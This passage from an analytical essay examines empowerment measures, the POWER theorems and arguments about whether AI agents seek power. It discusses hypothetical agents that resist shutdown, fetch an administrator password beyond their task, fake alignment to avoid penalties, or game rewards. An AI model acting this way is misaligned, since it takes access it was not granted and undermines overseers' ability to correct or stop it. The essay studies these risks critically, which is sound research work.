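The researcher must make several choices that the formula does not specify, and these can greatly change the score of the same agent in the same place.

The horizon n is the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values between 1 and 2.32 bits, which depended only on the walls next to the agent. Ten-step values ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and showed which parts of the maze were well connected. Salge and colleagues add that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other. Every cell would then have the same value, log₂ 100 or about 6.64 bits, so the measure could no longer be used to tell them apart. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

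The same thing could happen on the server in the log-clearing case, where the agent can reach another user's mail in only three commands. With a long-horizon measure, actually getting the password would hardly change the agent's score.

Some recent work replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time that depends on the discount factor γ. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a grid with two rooms and a door between them. At γ = 0.5, when the stopping time averages one step, both the door and the middle of each room scored high. At γ = 0.95, when it averages 19 steps, the high scores were around the door.

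Researchers also have to decide which parts of the world count as the later state. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their unlimited grid and varied only what the agent's sensor registered. When it registered only the agent's position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. When it also registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box.

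Measuring empowerment with too much sensor detail can be as unhelpful as measuring it with too little. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, every action sequence would lead to a different sensor reading, and all states would again score the same. Many servers, for example, save the commands that users type in a history file. If a researcher counted that file as part of the later state, an agent could get a high score by typing nonsense.

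Finally, open-loop empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, while closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what has happened so far. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and the agent then presses a red or a green button. A bell rings if the colours match, and only the bell counts as the later state. If the agent has to choose its button in advance, the bell will ring half the time whichever it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is 0. If it can see the light first, it can decide whether the bell rings, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

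Most early work used the open-loop version because it is easier to calculate, and Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the two to be small in most scenarios. Recent papers often use the closed-loop version. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses it for a person working alongside a robot, since the person can see what is happening while acting. A language model agent usually reads the output of one command before it writes the next, so the closed-loop version seems to suit it better too.

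### Measuring empowerment and maximising it

Measuring empowerment assigns a number to the agent's situation, and the agent need not have access to that number or aim to increase it. When an agent is trained to maximise empowerment, the number becomes its reward, so it learns to move towards states where the number is higher.

The classic result from measuring empowerment comes from a maze, where Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average distance to all the other cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest, so a ten-step calculation gave some information about the whole maze. This match isn't guaranteed, because, as Salge and colleagues note, a part of the world beyond the horizon could be completely different without affecting the score. The scores also describe the maze as much as the agent, and nothing in the experiment was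 trying to gain empowerment.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* is a classic study of empowerment maximisation. Salge, Glackin and Polani let an agent rearrange blocks in a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, with no task except to increase its empowerment. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different worlds, each suited to what the agent's body could do. When there were hazards, the agent changed its surroundings in ways that kept it alive and let it reach more of the world.

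Empowerment is already a maximum, but an agent can still increase it. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) states that the only way to do so is to go to more empowered states. That is true if the agent's body stays the same, but Klyubin and colleagues had also considered changing the sensors and the means of acting. In one of their experiments, simulated evolution selected the actions for an agent whose sensor had 16 possible readings. The best agents reached 4 bits, the limit for that sensor (log₂ 16 = 4). For a language model agent, a new tool or source of information would be the equivalent of a change of body.

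Until recently, researchers could maximise empowerment only in fairly simple worlds. Tiomkin and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the agent's actions are weak, and built a controller that balanced an upside-down pendulum without any external reward. At each moment, it chose the action expected to lead to the most empowerment next.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* extends the method to Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players collect materials, make tools and fight enemies. Ji and colleagues train two policies together. One learns a set of skills, or ways of behaving that lead to distinguishable results. The researchers estimate the empowerment of a starting state by how well they can tell from the results which skill the agent used. The other policy learns to reach states where this estimate is high.

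After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools with it, and learned to dodge and kill zombies. Early in training it also learned to build a shelter. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

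This is good evidence that agents will collect resources and protect themselves when empowerment is their reward. It doesn't show what agents with other rewards will do. The result also depended on the researchers' choice to count only the agent's inventory as the later state. If they had included health, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that made it less healthy.

Ji, Levine and colleagues give a simpler example of the same tendency. Their agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a grid world. A key at the top gives the agent access to areas it cannot otherwise enter. An agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key and takes it to the centre of the grid, where the agent has the largest number of distinguishable futures.

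They also asked whether a state with high empowerment is a good place to wait for a task. In worlds with a finite number of states, they proved that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward an agent can earn there, as long as the tasks are random and don't favour particular states. Because this is only a minimum, a state with less empowerment can still be the better place to wait. And if the likely tasks do favour some states, even high empowerment can be almost useless for them.

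### Effective empowerment

Ji and colleagues trace effective empowerment, the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which called it "actualized empowerment". Belikov calls it "on-policy empowerment". The measure also applies to agents that aren't trying to gain empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that it is well defined even if the agent is maximising some arbitrary reward.

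Effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, which is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. It also cannot exceed the uncertainty of the agent's own choice, H(A). The proof takes one line:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) ≤ H(A).

The inequality holds because H(A | S′), the uncertainty about the action that remains after an observer sees the result, cannot be negative. These quantities are all defined for a particular starting state, and A can be a single action or a sequence of actions.

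Suppose someone presses the left button 90% of the time and the right button 10% of the time. The uncertainty of that choice is about 0.47 bits. With perfect wiring, the lamp always shows which button the person pressed, so the effective empowerment is also 0.47 bits. On the box that lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, the effective empowerment drops to about 0.21 bits, though the box's empowerment is still 0.53 bits.

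The upper bound is useful when researchers can estimate how predictable someone's choices are but cannot measure the effects of those choices. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing assistant that completes text when it can predict what the person would write next. The bound implies that a predictable choice has little effective empowerment, so the assistant can make it for the person with little loss of empowerment and leave the less predictable choices to them.

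Researchers have to calculate effective empowerment separately for each starting state. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. In each room its next move is certain, so its effective empowerment is 0. If a researcher pooled the data from both rooms, the agent would seem to be making a varied choice with varied results.

The same bound applies to an agent that seeks power every time it can. If it always opens the backup when it finds one, that choice has no uncertainty, so its effective empowerment at that step is 0. An agent that opens the backup half the time could have up to 1 bit. Effective empowerment at the moment of choice therefore cannot be used to rank the two agents by how strongly they seek power, although the login may give either of them more options afterwards.

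## The case that agents will seek capacity

Spinoza holds that each thing strives to persevere in its being, but a further argument is needed to show that it also strives for ever more power. In a passage that Melamed quotes, the philosopher Michael Della Rocca argues that the threats to a person are many and varied, so there is "no telling which ability, which power, may come in handy". Anyone who strives to persevere will therefore strive for as much power as possible.

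In Part 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza takes as an axiom that for every particular thing there is a more powerful one that can destroy it. He infers that the power of external causes infinitely surpasses the force by which a person perseveres in existing (4p3). For example, a town that builds a wall against a two-metre flood can still lose its houses to a three-metre one. Melamed accepts this reasoning and concludes that our striving for power should be insatiable. He limits this to power that suits our nature, and remarks that striving to be like God would be no better than striving to become a rhombus.

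Della Rocca's argument works only if the protection gained from extra power outweighs the drawbacks. A hiker who packs for every emergency may walk too slowly to get off the mountain before dark. Storing a password does not slow a computer program down in this way, so the argument may apply better to software than to people.

### Resources for any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) similarly argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The drives he describes include self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. A system with a harmless goal could therefore do harm unless its designers took care to prevent it.

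Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns without any drive to do so. They file because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with other things they want. On Bostrom's account, an agent could likewise collect resources because they help it achieve its other goals, without having any drive to collect them.

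Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep acquiring resources if they took no effort to get and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom accepts that agents may not do this when resources are hard to get, or when competitors have already taken everything within reach.

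Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and score the agent on the final state of each one. Resources determine which actions the agent can take, and having more of them never removes an action. The agent may also find a "cheap lunch", a plan that requires some resources but doesn't permanently use them up, and that produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into making them.

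Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region where people live, and its current plan leaves that region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent cannot lower its score by using spare resources to extract more resources from the region than it spends. If it could use the gain to raise its score elsewhere, it has a reason to take those resources. In their model, the agent would trade with the inhabitants only as long as trade gained it more than force.

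Delay does not reduce utility in this model, because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent could therefore fetch the administrator password without any loss, whereas in the log-clearing case the same detour lowered the discounted reward.

### POWER

These arguments all treat power loosely, as whatever is useful for many purposes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise. They start from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state.

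The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted reward that an agent could expect if it started in state s and made the best possible choices for R. POWER is an average based on this value:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step, so POWER is on the same scale as the rewards.

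At a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is. If the reward there is r, its total discounted reward is r + γr + γ²r + …, or r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, r is 1/2 on average, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

An agent with more choice does better. Suppose it can stay where it is or move to a second place and stay there. An optimal agent knows both rewards and picks the place with the larger one. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the larger one is 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3. With three places to choose from, POWER would be 3/4, and with n places it would be n/(n + 1).

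A place adds less POWER if the agent can visit it but not stay there. If the agent has to come straight back from the second place each time, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

In their terms, an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Which action does so depends on the reward functions averaged to calculate POWER. If they all rewarded only the dead end, it would have the highest possible POWER. Claiming that agents generally seek POWER therefore requires a way to state what holds for most reward functions.

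### Counting reward functions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible assignments, and a piece of fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so staying alive is optimal in four of the six. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

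Turner and colleagues count in this way for every reward function. They list all the versions of the function made by rearranging its rewards among the states, then count how many favour each option. An option is favoured for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many versions favour it as favour the alternative. A tie meets this definition, but their theorems also give conditions under which the alternative does not meet it.

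Each rearrangement counts equally, however odd it would be as a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The result therefore may not hold for most of the reward functions that people would use.

### Why the side with more options wins

The main proof works by swapping rewards. In a simple example, an agent faces two doors, each opening onto a corridor. The left corridor leads to one room, L, and the right corridor leads to two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay forever in whichever room it enters. The right corridor and room A match the left corridor and room L step for step, so the right side contains a copy of the left side.

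If the rewards are 9 in L, 4 in A and 7 in B, with nothing in the corridors, the best room is on the left. Swapping the rewards of each matching pair gives L 4 and A 9, so the best room is then on the right.

Whenever left was better before the swap, right is better after it. The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, by following the matching route. On the left, it can now earn only what the copied part of the right side used to offer, which was never more than the best the right side offered.

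Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at most half of the reward functions can favour left. If room B has the largest reward, the reward function favours right both before and after the swap, so it has no partner that favours left. With three different rewards, four of the six possible arrangements favour right.

Turner and colleagues use matches of this kind to prove that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as the other state for most reward functions, and that an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. Both results hold at any discount factor, but the second also requires that the agent have no other way into the two sides. Few environments contain such exact copies, and making a corridor on the right one step longer would break the match.

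The conditions are easier to meet at γ = 1, when the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Only the pattern it settles into, such as staying in one room or circling between several, affects that average. Rewards along the way make no difference, so the corridors can have different lengths.

### Shutdown

These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent maximising average reward tends not to end up in any particular inescapable state when it could end up in others, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In the full Pac-Man game, death is one ending and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

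Their proof shows only that more rearrangements favour survival than death. Turner and Tadepalli add that if there are n separate ways of redirecting the agent from shutdown to something else, at least n rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours it. With 1,000 alternatives, shutdown is the best choice in at most one rearrangement in 1,001.

The ratio depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose the log-clearing agent can leave the disk in any of 1,000 arrangements and either stay on or switch itself off in each, which makes 2,000 possible endings. If they all have different rewards, shutting down at once, with the disk as it is, is best in only 1 case in 2,000. But the agent is off in half of the endings, so an optimal agent would eventually switch itself off in half of the cases. In this example, the theorem gives a strong reason to expect the agent to resist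 an early shutdown, but no reason to expect it to want to run for ever.

Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it physically could. They also conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Whose uncertainty it is

The person in Della Rocca's argument gathers power as insurance against unknown dangers. The optimal agent in these theorems, by contrast, knows its reward function and how the world works. Only an outside observer is unsure which reward function the agent has.

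An agent that goes through the right-hand door because the best reward is in room B would still do so if room A were closed off. The second room makes that door the best choice under more reward functions, but no agent has to choose it for the sake of having two rooms. Turner and colleagues therefore predict a tendency across a large group of possible agents without assuming that any of them desires power.

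Della Rocca's argument applies more directly to an agent that doesn't know its next task. Such an agent might fetch a password in case it proved useful, and the detour would take extra time even if the agent never used the password. Bostrom's account covers both cases, because a means can be useful for a goal the agent already has or for one it expects to get.

### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent fully observes the current state. They point out that trained policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also show that an action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most reward functions.

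The assumption that agents act optimally matters even for measuring power. You could follow a policy of buying next week's winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery when you don't know which ticket that is. Turner and colleagues suggest calculating POWER from the best policy the agent knows.

In their example, the left branch leads to two end states, both easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an all-knowing agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions has 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. So going right is power-seeking for the all-knowing agent but means giving up power for the other.

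Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition that they call retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if one change to its settings will always turn a choice of death into a choice of survival. The settings could be a reward function or something else. In one of their examples, the setting is a dial with six positions, and Pac-Man chooses death at position 1 and survival at the other five. A program that chooses death at every position isn't retargetable.

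This condition is very broad. A program that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random also meets it, and survives two times out of three without trying to survive, let alone to gain power. So "tending to seek power" in the theorem means only that the agent ends up on the side with more options under most settings.

The more interesting application is to training. Useful general-purpose agents must be able to do many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility makes them retargetable. If a learning program is too weak to find the treasure in a game, moving the treasure doesn't change its behavior. A better program goes wherever the reward is, so more of the possible reward functions will lead it to keep itself alive. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. Their theorem cannot show whether the training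 companies actually do is a fair sample of the possible settings.

### Seeking capacity for its own sake

The arguments so far concern power as a means to other goals. An agent seeks power instrumentally if it would stop once power no longer helped with its other goals, and intrinsically if it would continue. The agents that Ji and colleagues trained in Craftax-Classic sought empowerment intrinsically, because empowerment was their reward. It is harder to show that an agent with a different reward would also seek it intrinsically.

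*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues this for AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weights each by how well it fits the agent's experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is an approximation that avoids searching through every possible plan. It predicts its own future actions using a weighted mixture of candidate policies, and this mixture is written ζ (zeta).

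Hayashi and Takahashi have Self-AIXI choose the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) − λ ln[π*(a)/ζ(a)].

Q(a) is the agent's estimate of future reward after action a, π* is the optimal policy, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm, averaged over the actions of the optimal policy, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between π* and the mixture ζ and is zero when the two policies are identical. If the optimal policy always pressed the left button and the mixture pressed it half the time, the divergence would be 1 bit.

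They then rewrite the agent's variational empowerment over its next few actions as

variational empowerment = I − (sum of the gaps between π* and ζ),

where I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, the gaps shrink to zero, and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that it will seek power even when power brings no immediate advantage in reward.

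The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a small room has an empowerment of 1 bit, a workshop has 3 bits, and all the reward is in the small room. Suppose also that variational empowerment starts half a bit below empowerment in both places, at 0.5 and 2.5 bits, and that learning closes the gap. The agent now follows the optimal policy, so it goes to the small room and stays there. Its variational empowerment is as high as it can be in that room, but only a third of what it would be in the workshop.

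Variational empowerment is a lower bound on true empowerment, and it can rise because the estimate has improved while the agent's control stays the same. To show that an agent seeks empowerment, Hayashi and Takahashi would have to show that it prefers states where true empowerment is higher. Bringing the bound closer to the true value improves the estimate in every state and gives the agent no reason to move from one state to another.

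There are also problems with I. Hayashi and Takahashi define it as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, but in the derivation they fix the action probabilities at those of the optimal policy, which makes it effective empowerment. AIXI always takes the single best action, and an agent whose choice is certain has zero effective empowerment. They also offer a version of AIXI that spreads its choices over several actions, whose effective empowerment could be above zero.

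Defining the outcome is also a problem. Hayashi and Takahashi use the agent's whole history, which includes its own actions. Taken literally, this gives the same empowerment to all states with the same available actions, because the outcome always includes the actions taken. The same would happen on a server if the file of typed commands counted as part of the outcome.

The reinterpreted term is also optional, since setting λ to zero removes it and leaves the original Self-AIXI. Any power-seeking that came from this term would therefore come from a designer's decision to include it. The term's sign is also a problem, because a positive λ lowers the score of any action that the optimal policy favours more than the mixture does, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. In an appendix, λ is positive in one place and negative in another.

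Their long-run result also counts against an intrinsic motive. They report a proof that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much expected reward as an optimal agent, and argue that the extra term doesn't change this. In the long run, then, a preference for empowerment could affect the agent's choice only between options that were equally good for reward.

Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the intrinsic motive with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. They say that an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region with more control because it offers more potential for discovering valuable strategies later. This reason is instrumental, and an agent that cared only about long-term reward could have it too.

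### Power-seeking as a habit

Training is a more realistic route to intrinsic power-seeking. Turner's *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* suggests that agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, as well as for instrumental reasons. People train agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks require the agent to gain some power, such as access to files or control of a budget. Each success strengthens the computations that produced it. After thousands of jobs that began with a search for login details, an agent might search for them on a job that doesn't need them.

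A commenter on the post objected that this was ordinary instrumental behaviour. Muscles contract when nerves signal them, without weighing the purpose, and the movement still serves one. An agent facing unpredictable jobs would also be sensible to keep some spare computing power, much as people buy insurance. Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase, that he meant an agent that seeks power without a wider plan that calls for it.

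The two explanations lead to different predictions when power has no further use. Suppose the log-clearing agent knows that this is its last job and that the company will wipe the server in an hour. The administrator password is then useless as insurance. An agent that still opened the backup to get it would be acting more like the habit-driven agent Turner describes, although it might instead have failed to think through what it had been told. Leaving the backup alone would suggest that the agent's interest in passwords on other jobs was instrumental.

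Turner offers the habit only as a possibility, but the suggestion avoids the main weakness of Hayashi and Takahashi's argument because it doesn't require that the best policy for some reward favours power. The habit only needs to have been useful often enough during training and to persist afterwards.

### Spinoza's striving compared

Spinoza identifies a thing's striving, or *conatus*, with its actual essence (3p7), so nothing could lose its striving and go on existing. The striving is neither a means that the thing chooses nor an extra reward. By contrast, a designer can delete an empowerment bonus, and Omohundro thinks that careful design can counteract the drives he describes. A person doesn't adopt the striving as a goal, and it doesn't compete with the person's other goals, because on Spinoza's view people judge things to be good only because they already strive for them.

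On Della Rocca's reading, the desire for more power looks instrumental, since power helps a person persevere. But in 4p8d, which Melamed quotes, Spinoza treats increasing one's power and preserving one's being as nearly the same. He explains that people call a thing good if it is useful for preserving their being, and immediately restates this as increasing or aiding their power of acting, citing 3p7. If a thing's power is the very striving by which it perseveres, then gaining power strengthens that striving directly, rather than providing a separate means of persevering.

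Spinoza's doctrine doesn't support the idea that AI agents in particular will seek power. It covers everything that exists, so it applies to a pocket calculator as much as to a language model agent, and nobody expects a calculator to seek power. What a thing does to persevere depends on its particular nature, and we can't learn the nature of any given agent from 3p7.

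## The case that useful capacity need not be sought

Turner and colleagues say that, contrary to intuition, an optimal agent will not always take the action that leads to more POWER, the average of how well it could do over many possible goals. They give a counterexample in an appendix to the paper that contains their theorems.

### A detour that gains POWER

The agent starts at s₁ and can go north to s₂ or north-east to s₃. From s₂ it can settle anywhere it could from s₃, and it has a further option as well. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, s₂ has a POWER of 3/4 and s₃ has a POWER of 2/3, so the agent gains more POWER by going north. But the probability that north is optimal is only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for north-east.

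A simple layout produces all four numbers. s₂ is a room where the agent can stay forever, with a door to s₃, a landing where it can't stay. The landing has doors to two more rooms, B and C, where it can stay. From s₂ the agent can choose among three rooms to stay in, so its POWER is 3/4. From s₃ it can choose between two, so its POWER is 2/3.

Each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the best room is s₂, the agent should go north. If it is B or C, the agent could still get there by going north through s₂, but it would arrive a step later than if it went straight to the landing. The numbers hold as the discount factor approaches 1, where a one-step delay barely reduces the discounted reward, but an optimal agent still avoids it.

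POWER averages how good the best outcome is, so the size of an advantage matters. One time in three, s₂ is the best room, and its reward then exceeds the better of B and C by 1/4 on average. Multiplying the two gives 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the gap between 3/4 and 2/3. The other two times in three, north-east is better by a single step, which hardly affects POWER. But an agent picks the better option however small the difference, so which option is better under most reward functions depends on how often each one comes out ahead. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a "median".

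In the log-clearing case, fetching the administrator password is a detour of the same kind, because it gains POWER but only delays the job.

The example depends on the overlap between the two routes. The theorems apply at a fork where one-way doors lead to separate places, and there the side with more options is usually the better choice as well as the one with more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. A gain in POWER therefore predicts which one-way door an optimal agent will choose better than it predicts whether the agent will make a detour.

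### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Bostrom argues that because power would help agents with many different goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

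Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't give these up for a large gain. An agent's other values can likewise keep it from seeking power that it would find useful.

An agent may also leave power alone because of what it would have to give up to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way to the shop.

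Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring power would have few downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That is correct, but the answer may be weaker when the agent is software. A program that can run several processes at once could fetch the milk and gather resources at the same time, so gathering resources would delay a great many goals only slightly.

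How far an agent goes to get something useful matters too. As Thorstad points out, most people seek some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad. Other states have destroyed their neighbours. Territory was useful to both kinds of state, so its usefulness doesn't explain the difference.

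### Carlsmith's argument

Thorstad's main target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As Thorstad sets it out, Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents, he argues, will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe.

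In this argument, the usefulness of power is a reason to expect misaligned agents to seek it. It is also a reason to think alignment is difficult, because there are few useful goals for which power would be worthless.

Defenders of the argument also point to cases in which training has gone wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but thinks they are far too mild to support Carlsmith's conclusion. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but to disempower humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that loss.

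This is a good objection to the claim that most agents will seek power. It is less effective against Carlsmith's premise, which is only that *some* misaligned systems will. If one agent in 1,000 would take administrator rights whenever it could, a company running 50,000 agents would have about 50 to worry about. But we can't infer from the usefulness of those rights whether the proportion is one in 1,000, one in ten or zero, or which agents would take them.

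### What a refusal is worth

Thorstad's case that language models won't go so badly wrong rests partly on answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered no, explaining that its goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening chests.

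Thorstad describes GPT-4o as far from the best model, and takes its answers to show that even a mediocre model understands what people mean by a badly worded goal. The answers are good evidence of that. The model's age does little to weaken this evidence, because newer models presumably understand the question at least as well.

GPT-4o's age matters more if its answers are supposed to show how agents will behave. GPT-4o was giving its opinion of a terrible plan described to it in a chat, whereas newer models carry out long jobs on real computers. During those jobs, the agent has to notice for itself when the next command goes beyond what it is authorized to do, and that command is usually something routine, like opening a backup file.

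A refusal also does little to distinguish a well-meaning agent from one that only pretends to mean well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable agent with misaligned goals would follow human preferences as long as it expected people to penalise it otherwise. Such an agent would also refuse to give everyone tumours. Suppose 99% of well-meaning agents and 95% of ill-meaning ones would refuse. A refusal then raises the odds that an agent means well by a factor of only 1.04.

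In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) himself distinguished understanding morality from being motivated by it. He insisted that anyone who thinks superintelligent agents will lack moral motivation must argue for this and not assume it. Anyone who thinks they will have it must also argue for that view, and a conversation with GPT-4o is not enough to support it. Tests in which the agent has the tools to break a rule and something to gain by doing so, such as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, are much better evidence.

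### Objections to the theorems

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover shutdown, but Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown is different from wanting to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that already wanted to disempower them, but an agent might also avoid shutdown to save the whales. That is true, although an agent that disables its off switch to save the whales still takes some power from the person holding the switch.

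He also proposes a thought experiment about the way reward functions are counted in the theorems. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If there are 9,000 places to settle in Dreamland and 1,000 outside it, and every place has an independent random reward, the best place is in Dreamland nine times out of ten.

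A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, and would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting every state separately, which Turner and colleagues used to reach their conclusion about shutdown.

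Dreamland makes it hard to treat the count as a probability, though it doesn't show that the conclusion about shutdown is false. The states outside Dreamland may differ in ways that many goals are about, such as whether the logs are gone or the coffee is made, while the states inside don't. Most realistic goals would then favour staying outside. But this argument relies on a claim about which goals agents have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such a claim.

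Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

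This is convincing about a person whose values are known. Someone who knew nothing about an agent would have to spread their guesses over its possible goals somehow, and counting every arrangement equally is one way to do that. But the developers of an AI agent know something about it, because they trained it.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by counting only the reward functions under which everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal. They call these functions the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the training perfectly. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent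 ignored it and ran to the end.

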